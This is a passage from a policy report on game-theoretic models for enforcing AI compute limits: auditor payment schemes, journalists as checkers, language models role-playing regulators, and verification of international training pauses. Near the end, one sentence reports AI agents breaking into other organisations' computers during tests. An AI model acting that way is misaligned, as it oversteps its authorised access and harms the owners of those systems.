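Each company does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, so both earn 30 when they could have earned 49.

When the prize is large, two safe companies earn more than two unsafe ones if *p* is below 1/s. But companies that copy success tend to settle on safety only if *p* is below 1/(3s). Bova calls the range between these values the "dilemma zone", where regulation could help. (The paper's text reverses both inequalities and omits *s* from one payoff, but its example fits the version here.) When *s* is 1.5, the zone covers disaster risks (1 − *p*) from 33 to 78 per cent.

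Those risks are so high because the basic model counts only the companies' own losses. In a version that also counts losses to outsiders, auditing improves welfare in many more cases. That version is closer to the concerns behind compute thresholds.

Each pair of companies has an auditor. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a poor one never does. The good auditor loses 1 by spending on staff and tools, and the poor one breaks even. A company that is caught must slow to half the safe speed, and then beats a safe rival only one time in three. Under a good auditor, an unsafe company facing a safe rival has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 44, less than the 49 it would earn by being safe.

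Companies see how good their auditor is before they choose whether to act safely, so they can act safely under a good auditor and unsafely under a poor one. This is why how auditors are paid matters so much.

### Bounties and vigilant incentives

The table compares ways of paying auditors when companies respond to audit quality in this way. Each payment is 1.2 per company.

| Payment | Good auditor earns | Poor auditor earns | Auditors become |
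|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | poor |
| Unconditional | 0.2 | 1.2 | poor |
| Bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 | poor |
| Paid in advance, withdrawn if the auditor misses a violation | 0.2 | 0 | good |

Bova calls the bounty an "adversarial incentive" and the last scheme a "vigilant incentive". No bounty is large enough to work here, because a good auditor has nobody to catch and so never earns it. A bounty may also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations. Munich's ticket inspectors faced a similar problem.

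For the vigilant incentive to work, the payment *g* must satisfy

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²).

Here r_l and r_h are the profits that a poor and a good auditor make without the payment, and p_l is the poor auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. This chance appears to be squared because the auditor has to catch two unsafe rivals. In the example, *g* must be above 1. If poor auditors caught half of unsafe companies, *g* would have to be above 1.33.

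Too large a payment can reduce welfare in Bova's model, because auditors then restrain companies even where society would gain from faster development. A modest payment avoids most of this. At a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose two companies stay unsafe regardless has only a 36 per cent chance of catching both of them, so it expects to lose 0.57 and gives up. A government regulator with the same 60 per cent detection rate would keep going, which would eliminate unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but also slow companies outside it.

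Bova treats the auditors' ability to give up as a safeguard against overregulation. That ability is more worrying for hidden training runs, because the developers with the most to gain are the hardest to deter, and auditors would have the weakest incentive to keep looking for their runs.

Adding bounties to vigilant incentives makes them less effective. The scheme collapses when 20 per cent of the money goes to bounties, but it can still work at 10 per cent. The likely reason is that, out of a total payment of 1.2, a 20 per cent share for bounties leaves 0.96 for vigilant incentives, just below the minimum of 1, while a 10 per cent share leaves 1.08. With a total payment of 1.5, 20 per cent could probably go to bounties without the scheme collapsing.

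The baseline model has 50 companies and 50 auditors. Reducing the auditors to ten makes no difference, but reducing the companies to ten weakens the incentive, because a small population copies successful strategies less reliably. This result is awkward for compute governance, which covers so few developers.

Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the findings, so a fee cannot include a bounty for finding violations or extra money from the developer for a favourable report. But in Bova's model, a fixed fee alone gives auditors no reason to invest in quality. The state would need another way to penalise missed violations, such as withdrawing a public payment or an auditor's licence.

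### Can journalists do the checking?

Conditional trust requires users to know how well the regulator is doing. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), users learn this from a fourth population of journalists and other commentators, who can investigate either developers or regulators.

An investigation costs a commentator c_I and always produces a correct recommendation. A commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong with probability p_w. Correct recommendations bring a reputational benefit b_I, and wrong ones cost c_w. When all users follow recommendations, investigating pays if

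p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I.

When p_w is 0.5 and c_w is 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile for any positive benefit, but one that costs 5 is worthwhile only if the benefit is above 9.

When commentators report accurately on developers, the simulations often end with safe AI and lax regulators. An exposed developer loses its sales, worth 4, whereas the regulator's penalty is only 1.5. When commentators report on regulators instead, the results resemble those for conditional trust, and enforcement must still cost less than the funding it protects.

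The model probably overstates how durable the commentators' incentive is, because it assumes that a commentator who doesn't investigate is just as likely to be wrong when every developer is safe as when some are not. In reality, a journalist could call every product safe without investigating and nearly always be right. If the chance of being wrong fell to 5 per cent, the benefit would again have to exceed 9, even for the cheap investigation. Safe behaviour by developers would then undermine journalists' reason to investigate, just as it does for a regulator who earns money by catching unsafe developers.

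Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the regulator and let users choose between trusting and checking. A user can adopt every product, refuse every product, follow free but random advice, or pay for a source that is right with probability *q*. In one of their examples, *q* is 0.9, the source costs 0.05, a safe product brings the user 0.4 and an unsafe one costs 0.8. From these payoffs, a user's best choice depends on how many developers are safe:

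| Share of developers who are safe | User's best choice |
|---|---|
| below about 30% | refuse everything |
| about 30% to 88% | pay to check |
| above about 88% | adopt without checking |

When users check products for safety, developers profit from making them safe. But once nearly all developers are safe, users no longer find it worthwhile to check, and unsafe products return. The simulations therefore move in cycles, much like an inspection game in which the public is the inspector.

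They can also end with all developers unsafe and all users refusing. In one example that starts with an equal mix of user strategies, this happens if 45 per cent of developers are safe at first, but cooperation keeps recovering if 50 per cent are. In a similar setting, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6 per cent led to this collapse. A smaller simulated population could escape it when users and developers occasionally tried strategies at random.

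Even accurate reporting can't make safety worthwhile for a developer if safety costs too much. If every user pays to check, a developer still gains from safety only when it costs less than (2q − 1) times the income from a sale, where q is the accuracy of the reports. The limit is 80 per cent of that income at 90 per cent accuracy, and 20 per cent at 60 per cent accuracy.

### Language models in the roles

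In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game of users, developers and regulators. They used Mistral Large and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both now well behind the frontier. In each game, three agents running on the same model took one role each. A prompt gave them the rules and payoffs, and they couldn't communicate. The games lasted one round or ten.

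When trust is unconditional, the evolutionary model usually predicts that users adopt, developers build unsafely and regulators are lax. When GPT-4o played these roles in one-round games with unconditional trust, its users mostly refused to adopt, its regulators enforced more often than predicted, and its developers were split between safe and unsafe development. When enforcement was expensive, Mistral Large's users tended to adopt, its developers to build safely and its regulators to enforce, a combination that the theory rules out.

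Under conditional trust, the difference between the two models reversed. GPT-4o became more cooperative whether enforcement was cheap or expensive, though theory predicts this only when enforcement is cheap. Mistral Large switched to refusal, unsafe development and lax regulation, even when enforcement was cheap and theory predicts full cooperation.

Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o became less cooperative and its users' trust remained low, although research on other games suggests that repetition encourages cooperation. Mistral Large's cooperation fell at first and then recovered. In the repeated game it favoured cooperation under conditional trust, whereas it had done the reverse in the single-round game.

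Buscemi and colleagues also gave the agents personalities, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator, in one setting where theory predicts full cooperation. Both models then mostly produced refusal, unsafe development and lax regulation. The researchers hypothesize that the models mix the payoffs in the prompt with patterns from their training data.

These experiments are weak evidence about institutions. A real regulator has a budget, legal duties and staff who may disagree, and it can learn over years from its own failures and from other agencies. A language model playing a regulator faces no consequences for its decisions. When all three players run on the same model, the game is more like one person playing every side than a meeting of separate organisations. Switching from one model to another can also reverse a result, so it is hard to say which of the two, if either, resembles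 a regulator. The experiments are better evidence of how these models might behave if someone asked them to help make regulatory decisions.

### When the public cannot see inspections

Alalawi and colleagues mention that a public regulator could monitor large training runs, but none of these models includes such monitoring. Any conclusion about hidden runs is therefore an inference from the models, and some of the incentives they describe are weaker when runs are hidden.

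Conditional trust depends on users who would suffer from poor regulation. A developer's customers may instead benefit from a hidden run, because they get a better product while others bear the danger. In the three-population model, such users adopt the product regardless of what the regulator does. If the developer keeps the model for its own use, there are no customers to refuse it. A legislature that controls the regulator's budget is a more promising substitute for users, since it can represent the people at risk.

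The legislature would still need to know whether the inspectors were doing their job well. If they found few violations, that could mean that developers were complying or that the inspectors weren't looking. Publishing the number of inspections wouldn't show how carefully the inspectors worked.

An independent body could test the inspectors by secretly arranging undeclared runs for them to find. If careful inspectors find 80 per cent of such runs, they would miss all four tests in a year only 0.16 per cent of the time, so missing all four would be strong evidence of carelessness. The legislature could make funding depend on the results, which would give inspectors a reason to stay alert even when every developer complies. Realistic tests could be expensive, since renting 30,000 chips at the earlier price of €2 per chip-hour costs €1.44 million a day.

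Private auditors pose a similar problem. Bova's model of the vigilant incentive assumes that the government always discovers a violation that the auditor missed. Suppose the government discovers it only with probability *z*, and a careful audit costs €1 million more than a careless one that finds nothing. If developers hide runs from careless auditors and comply under careful ones, the auditor's payment must exceed €1/*z* million to make careful audits worthwhile. That is €5 million if the government discovers one missed run in five and €50 million if it discovers one in fifty, and no payment is enough if the government can never find a hidden run by itself.

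### A provider that has to report its customer

A compute provider with a duty to report is like an auditor, except that it also earns rent from the company it watches. In the earlier example, where the provider was assumed to know about the undeclared run already, reporting the customer cost it a contract with €43 million in profit. But a provider can also decide how closely to monitor its customers, and a fine for knowingly staying silent gives it a reason to avoid learning about undeclared runs.

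A bounty for reports wouldn't solve this. It would have to exceed €43 million to cover the lost contract, and a provider with a reputation for careful monitoring would rarely collect one. By Bova's logic, the government could instead give every provider a regular payment or another benefit, such as access to public contracts, and withdraw it if the regulator found an undeclared run that the provider hadn't reported, whether or not the provider had known about it.

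Suppose careful monitoring costs a provider €2 million and the regulator independently finds 20 per cent of the runs that a careless provider misses. If customers respond to careful monitoring by declaring their runs and continuing to rent, the benefit has to be worth more than 2 / 0.2 = €10 million. If they would move to a less careful provider instead, the careful provider also loses €43 million, and the benefit has to be worth more than (2 + 43) / 0.2 = €225 million. A rule that makes every provider monitor to the same standard would greatly reduce the benefit needed, provided that customers couldn't move to a country without the rule.

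## When can rival states sustain a verified limit on training?

Rival states can sustain a verified limit if each would discover a secret advance early enough and often enough to make cheating unprofitable. The monitoring must also cost less than either state gains from the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives both conditions for two countries that agree to pause AI development. In the main example, the conditions hold for about a year and a half, then fail because growing compute leaves less and less time to respond.

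### A penalty without a regulator

A company that hides a training run from its own government risks a fine or exclusion from the market. No authority can impose these penalties on the United States or China, or on a company whose secret run its government supports. Each state chooses whether to enter an agreement, and if one cheats, the only penalty is whatever the other does in response.

Gan's model has a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The two countries consider a 36-month pause in which both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Because the pause is a complete halt, the model has no compute threshold, but a country that wanted to exceed a threshold would face a similar choice. The pause resembles Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which two powers pause frontier development in 2035, train models only in audited data centres,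 and restart in 2040.

The table gives one country's payoff before it pays for monitoring. The payoffs are the same for both countries.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 (breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

Gan derives these numbers from assumptions about each country's payoff. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

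Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Both advance and get 1.0, although they could have had 2.5.

To avoid a race, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, the two states race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring up front, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. If only one advances, the monitoring may reveal it in time for the other to restart its own programme.

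The threat to restart works only if the country would really carry it out. Restarting brings the race payoff of 1.0 and waiting brings 0.6, so here it would. In general, restarting is worthwhile when

(1 − p₂)V > Δc + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

V is the country's share of strategic control in a race, p₁ is the chance of catastrophe when one country advances, and p₂ is the chance when both do. Δc is the extra cost of development, and Y is the value of survival apart from control. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

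### Why a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough

A country that successfully breaks out of the limit gets a payoff of 3.2, which is 0.7 more than the 2.5 it gets from cooperating. If its rival finds out in time, its payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. Cheating therefore stops being better than cooperating when the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or 32 per cent. The same calculation applies to a developer facing a fine, except that no legislature can raise the penalty for a state.

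At that level of monitoring, about 68 per cent of attempted breakouts would succeed. Attempting one would still bring no advantage on average, because the expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as the payoff from cooperation.

The chance of detection depends on how intensively the countries monitor and how long they have. Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce during a breakout, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). With C for cooperation, T for breakout and R for the race, monitoring deters a breakout when

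m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383.

With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.0319. Monitoring at that rate would take 31 months on average to detect a breakout, so it deters through the chance of early detection.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. A country gains C − R = 1.5 from cooperation, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs. If monitoring costs η for each unit of *m*, the country agrees to pay for it only when

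m ≤ (C − R) / η.

Gan sets η at 27, which makes the limit 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. At the start of the pause, the countries need only 0.0319. This reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still well above the 1.0 it would get from racing.

The two limits meet when 0.383 / w = 0.0556, so the critical response window w is 6.89 months. If a country has less time than this to respond, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would cost more than cooperation is worth.

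A government may want more than deterrence, since its rival could miscalculate or value a breakout more highly than the government expected. Reducing the chance of a successful breakout from 68 to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than the 1.5 it gains. Even if each country spent its entire gain on monitoring at the start of the pause, about half of breakouts would succeed.

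Racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries have signed, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by advancing than by waiting to discover the cheating. As with two rival developers, even a slight suspicion can lead a country to race when monitoring is at its minimum.

Extra monitoring would make the agreement more robust. If the countries raised monitoring, *m*, from 0.0319 to 0.045 at the start of the pause, then under Gan's payoffs each would do best to comply as long as it put the chance that the other was cheating below about 48 per cent. The extra monitoring would reduce the payoff from cooperation, after monitoring costs, from 1.64 to 1.29.

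### Why the response window shrinks

According to Gan, a 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered and taking countermeasures in time. A state responding to a breakout has to do all three within the response window. For a breakout by the follower, Gan defines this window as the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart.

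The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. At first it accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress, but near the end the follower relies on its own research. This is why a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

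During the pause, the capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the pace of research, so the potential pace of research doubles every year. A follower that cheats in the second year starts from the same capability as one that cheats in the first, but with far more compute.

A simplified version with a constant research speed shows the effect. If diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and initially contributes *u* times as much as the follower's own research, the catch-up time is

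ln(1 + u) / δ.

If the catch-up time is 12 months and the lead is six months, *u* is about 3.9. Doubling the follower's own research halves *u* and cuts the catch-up time to about 8.2 months. In Gan's full calculation, where research speeds up over time, the catch-up time after one year of the pause is 8.61 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff after monitoring costs | Can the countries sustain the pause? |
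|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | no |

The catch-up time reaches its critical value of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but each country would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The observable gap between the two countries' AI systems would be the same as on the first day.

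If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and cooperation lasts until the model stops applying at month 31.8. By then, the rest of the 36-month pause is too short for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.79 months but have only 12 even at the start, so they never reach an agreement.

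A slow response also shortens the agreement. At the original cost, cooperation lasts through month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme, and through month 10.9 if it needs two. Faster growth in compute has a similar effect, with cooperation lasting only through month 10.9 when compute doubles every three months instead of six.

Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but an agreement could limit it. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, a secret advance would take just as long in month 24 as in month 1, and the window would stay open. Inspectors would then have to look for undeclared chips as well as undeclared training, since a country could secretly stockpile chips and leave them idle until it was ready to break out.

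### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

The date of 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan's paper is a single-author preprint with invented payoffs and monitoring costs. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all the output. The catch-up time estimates rest on figures from the AI Futures Project's scenario, which are judgments rather than measurements.

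The model also fixes the leader's response window at 12 months, even though the leader's compute grows too. Suppose the leader could gain a decisive advantage by secretly making as much progress as it would make in the first 12 months at full speed. As its compute grows, this would take less and less time, and cooperation would end at month 12.4.

Rivals of similar strength have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so an agreement can't begin at the original monitoring cost, though it can at half that cost. The agreement also ends sooner, in month 10.8, if the leader would get 55 per cent of strategic control in a race instead of 50 per cent, because the follower then has less to gain from cooperating.

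An agreement can also include terms that make it last longer. In Gan's example, if the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors can verify this, the chance of catastrophe under cooperation falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent. This makes cooperation more valuable and a breakout less tempting, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

Cheating on a pause may give the follower only a temporary lead. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader pauses for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for military advantage before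 its rival restarted.

A higher risk of catastrophe from racing makes cooperation more valuable, but it can also make the threat that enforces cooperation less credible. Racing carries a 40 per cent risk in the game, but 80 per cent in Gan's simulation of the underlying scenario, against 2.3 per cent for a completed 36-month pause. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the countries can sustain cooperation only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

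The simulated benefit of pausing also depends on what happens after one country finishes. If the first country to reach the final level can end the danger from both programmes, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent. If the other country continues its programme, the pause cuts it only from 99 to 79 per cent.

The model does not allow for false findings of cheating. A firm can appeal an inspector's false finding, but a government that wrongly believes its rival has cheated may restart the race before anyone can correct the mistake.

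### RAND's two models of the race

Two studies from the research organisation RAND examine when countries would want to slow down at all in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Neither study models compute inspections.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

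Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate whatever each expects the other to do. If it is less than *c*, the game has two equilibria, one where both keep to the normal pace and one where both accelerate.

Each cell in the next table shows one country's expected payoff, using invented values of A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2. With these values, the reward for accelerating is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

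| Shared cost *c* | Neither accelerates | Only this country accelerates | Only the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 4 |

With the lower cost, a country gains 0.8 by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is unstable. With the higher cost, it would lose 1.2, so neither country has a reason to accelerate first. But in both rows, a country whose rival accelerates gains 1.8 by doing the same, because the shared cost is already certain. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium even when greater danger makes restraint possible.

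This assumption also explains why the threat to race is always credible in RAND's model but not in Gan's. A second racer adds no danger in RAND's model but does in Gan's, so a country in Gan's model may hold back even after its rival has cheated. Abraham and colleagues mention a possible extension in which risk rises with the number of racers.

In a repeated version of the game, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and the game ends when it does. Countries can agree to keep to the normal pace and to accelerate permanently if either one breaks the agreement. If they get no benefit from AI before AGI arrives, then with the figures from the first row, cheating gains a country 1.8 if AGI arrives in that round, but also makes an eventual loss of 1 certain. Cooperation is therefore stable as long as the chance that AGI arrives in any one round is below 1 / 1.8, or 56 per cent.

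A round is the time one country takes to notice that the other has accelerated and to respond. The condition therefore resembles Gan's response window, since cooperation fails if the prize is likely to arrive before the response. Abraham and colleagues don't model monitoring, but they point out that punishment can work only if countries can detect cheating.

Cooperation is easier if two cautious countries earn more from their existing AI systems than two reckless ones, and harder if a country can raise its income by accelerating alone. The model holds the chance of AGI constant, so acceleration changes who is likely to win but doesn't bring AGI any closer. This assumption leaves out one of the main reasons for concern about a race.

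*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and reaches a more pessimistic result. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, each of which makes competition worse. Repeated play can have the opposite effect in Abraham and colleagues' model, so policymakers can't count on a long rivalry to produce restraint by itself. In a final version, Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

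In both RAND studies, cooperation depends on governments taking the shared danger seriously. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that they should. They think racing is much more dangerous than its supporters admit and that the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, *c* is larger and A − B smaller than people assume, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game with two equilibria. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and note that a country's own behaviour influences its opponent. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues that faster AGI development could improve stability, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned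 with RAND.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which states sabotage the projects of any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. In Gan's game, this could leave a detected cheater worse off than a race would. If sabotage left it with a payoff of 0.4 instead of 1.0, a 25 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter a breakout. But Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the threat isn't credible, that intelligence about a rival's progress is too unreliable and that there is no clear threshold for when an attack would be justified. Mazarr also considers the policy destabilising and prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. These objections are strong, because deterrence requires a government to know what will trigger an attack and to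 believe that the attack will come. A state that feared sabotage could also hide its data centres, which would make a verified agreement harder to reach.

### When inspections reveal too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states seldom agree to limit arms because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten their security. Inspectors checking a limit on AI training might learn how a country trains its models or get a chance to copy them. A list of declared data centres would also help anyone planning to sabotage them.

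Gan acknowledges that this objection lies outside the model, whose monitoring costs cover only resources. If each unit of monitoring also exposed secrets worth as much as the monitoring itself, the total cost would double and the countries would never reach an agreement. If the agreement instead exposed secrets worth a fixed 0.3 to each country, however much they monitored, they could spend only 1.2 on monitoring instead of 1.5. The critical window would rise to 8.6 months, and cooperation would end at about month 12.

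Leaks could do further damage by speeding up diffusion. In Gan's calculations, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If inspections meant to protect the leader helped the follower learn from it, the catch-up time would shrink and the leader would have less time to respond.

Engineers have tried to answer this objection by designing checks that reveal only whether a country is complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes six layers of verification. They are meant to confirm that declared computing obeys the rules and that no large undeclared computing exists, without exposing models, data or code.

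| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | a rival may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | devices that both sides have vetted check the data passing between chips | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work and compare the total with measurements | the method has unsolved technical problems and probably needs separate, secure computers |
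| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations | success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff members' accounts | staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | each state gathers its own evidence | other states can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues intend each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself once fully developed. Under Gan's model, much weaker layers could also be useful. If six independent layers each had a 6.2 per cent chance of revealing a breakout within the response window, together they would reach the 32 per cent needed for deterrence. As with checks on chips, this calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, but a state that controls its whole AI workforce might defeat whistleblowers and interviews at the same time.

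Both sides must also be able to trust the chip designs. A chip that reports on its owner could contain a hidden weakness that lets its designer spy on the owner or disable the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification and put both processors in every device. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could exploit a flaw in its own processor without the other processor exposing it.

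The blocs would still need a tamper-proof casing that both could trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's casing inside the other's. They also want international staff to monitor production and test a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised and inspectors tested one device in every thousand produced, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one compromised device.

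Much of this hardware has only been proposed. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that countries could evade the checks on and around chips until research makes substantial progress. They base their assessment on published work and 18 expert interviews, and nobody has yet tested the full system against a determined state.

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies are available sooner. Intelligence agencies also don't need the inspected country to cooperate by opening its data centres. But in Gan's game every finding is true and public, and a real government may be unable to publish what its spies have learned without exposing them. If it restarts its programme on secret evidence, its rival can't tell whether it really suspects a breakout or is using the claim as a pretext for its own.

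## How well do the models describe actual enforcement?

The models explain the incentives behind enforcement fairly well, but no regulator could yet use them to set an inspection rate or a fine, because nobody has measured most of the inputs for AI training. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on large AI models since August 2026, and so far it has sent written questions. Its most serious cases concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers during tests, not hidden training runs.

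### What an inspection model is for

Avenhaus sorts inspection models by use. Inspectors use operational models to decide how much to inspect. Conceptual models clarify the problem without producing numbers to act on. Structural models show how the best strategy depends on the details, especially what the inspected party learns during the game.

His operational example is ticket checking in Munich. If the fare is *f*, the fine is *b* and checking one passenger costs *e*, the operator should check a share f / b of passengers, and a share e / b will ride without paying. With an invented fare of €2, a fine of €40 and a cost of €1 per check, inspectors check 5 per cent of passengers and 2.5 per cent ride without paying. Each check then brings in an average of €1 in fines (2.5 per cent of €40), which exactly covers its cost.

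Munich's real inspection rate was roughly what the formula recommends. But the fines recovered only half the cost of the inspectors, while the model predicts they would recover all of it. Avenhaus blames dodgers who recognised inspectors, as well as differences in how often, when and how long people travel, which the inspectors didn't take into account. The model got one of its two main predictions wrong even though the fare was published, the fine was fixed and there were plenty of passengers to observe.

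Avenhaus uses arms control as his conceptual example. A state complies if the chance of missing a violation is below 1 / (1 + gain / penalty), so a state whose gain is half the penalty complies when inspectors miss fewer than two violations in three. Nobody can put a value on a secret weapons programme, but the formula still shows how better detection can make up for a weak penalty. Avenhaus also answers officials who complain that game theorists always assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. He replies that theorists cannot show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what the state would gain by cheating.

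One example is a nuclear or chemical facility with one inspection during the year and a thorough one at the end, which finds any violation. The longer a violation goes undetected, the more the violator gains. Suppose the earlier inspection never fails or raises a false alarm. If the violator can see it take place, the inspector should come at mid-year, so that cheating lasts six months whether it starts on the first day or right after the visit. To deter cheating, the penalty must then be at least half the gain from a full year of it. If the violator can't see the inspection and has to plan in advance, the inspector should pick a random moment in the first 63 per cent of the year, and a penalty of 37 per cent of the full year's gain is enough. For a violation worth €60 million a year, this lowers the minimum penalty from €30 million to €22 million.

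Avenhaus concludes that even an experienced theorist can hardly predict how a small change to an inspection problem will alter its solution. This is a reason to be cautious about applying old results to chips.

Most models of compute governance are conceptual. Models of commitment, rival developers and response windows are structural, because their results depend on which player moves first and what each player can observe. Shavit's sampling formula comes closest to an operational model because it gives the number of chips to inspect, but it requires chips that record the computations they run.

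### The numbers a regulator would need

| Quantity | What is known for AI training | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from hiding a run | no published measurement | what developers would save in compliance costs and delay |
| Penalty | the legal maximum | how often an authority would impose it |
| Detection probability | 96 per cent in Kimpson and colleagues' simulated data centres | any test on real runs that a developer tried to hide |
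| False-alarm rate | 1 per cent in the same simulation | a rate for real data centres |
| Cost of an inspection | some staff numbers | the cost of a single inspection |

Laboratory experiments on inspection don't fill these gaps, because the experimenters chose the payoffs themselves.

Staffing is the best clue to inspection costs. The EU added 38 people to its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. If each costs €150,000 a year, an invented figure, the new staff cost €5.7 million a year, about the price of one inspection in the running example. They also have many duties besides inspections.

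The formulas' inputs are too uncertain for regulators to get useful advice from them. Suppose a regulator thinks the gain from hiding a run is between €30 million and €120 million, the chance that an inspection detects it is between 40 and 90 per cent, and the penalty developers actually expect if caught is between €150 million and €300 million. At the favourable end of each range, inspecting just over 11 per cent of runs deters hiding. At the unfavourable end, no inspection rate is high enough, because even inspecting every run produces an expected penalty of only €60 million, half the €120 million gain.

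### The enforcement record

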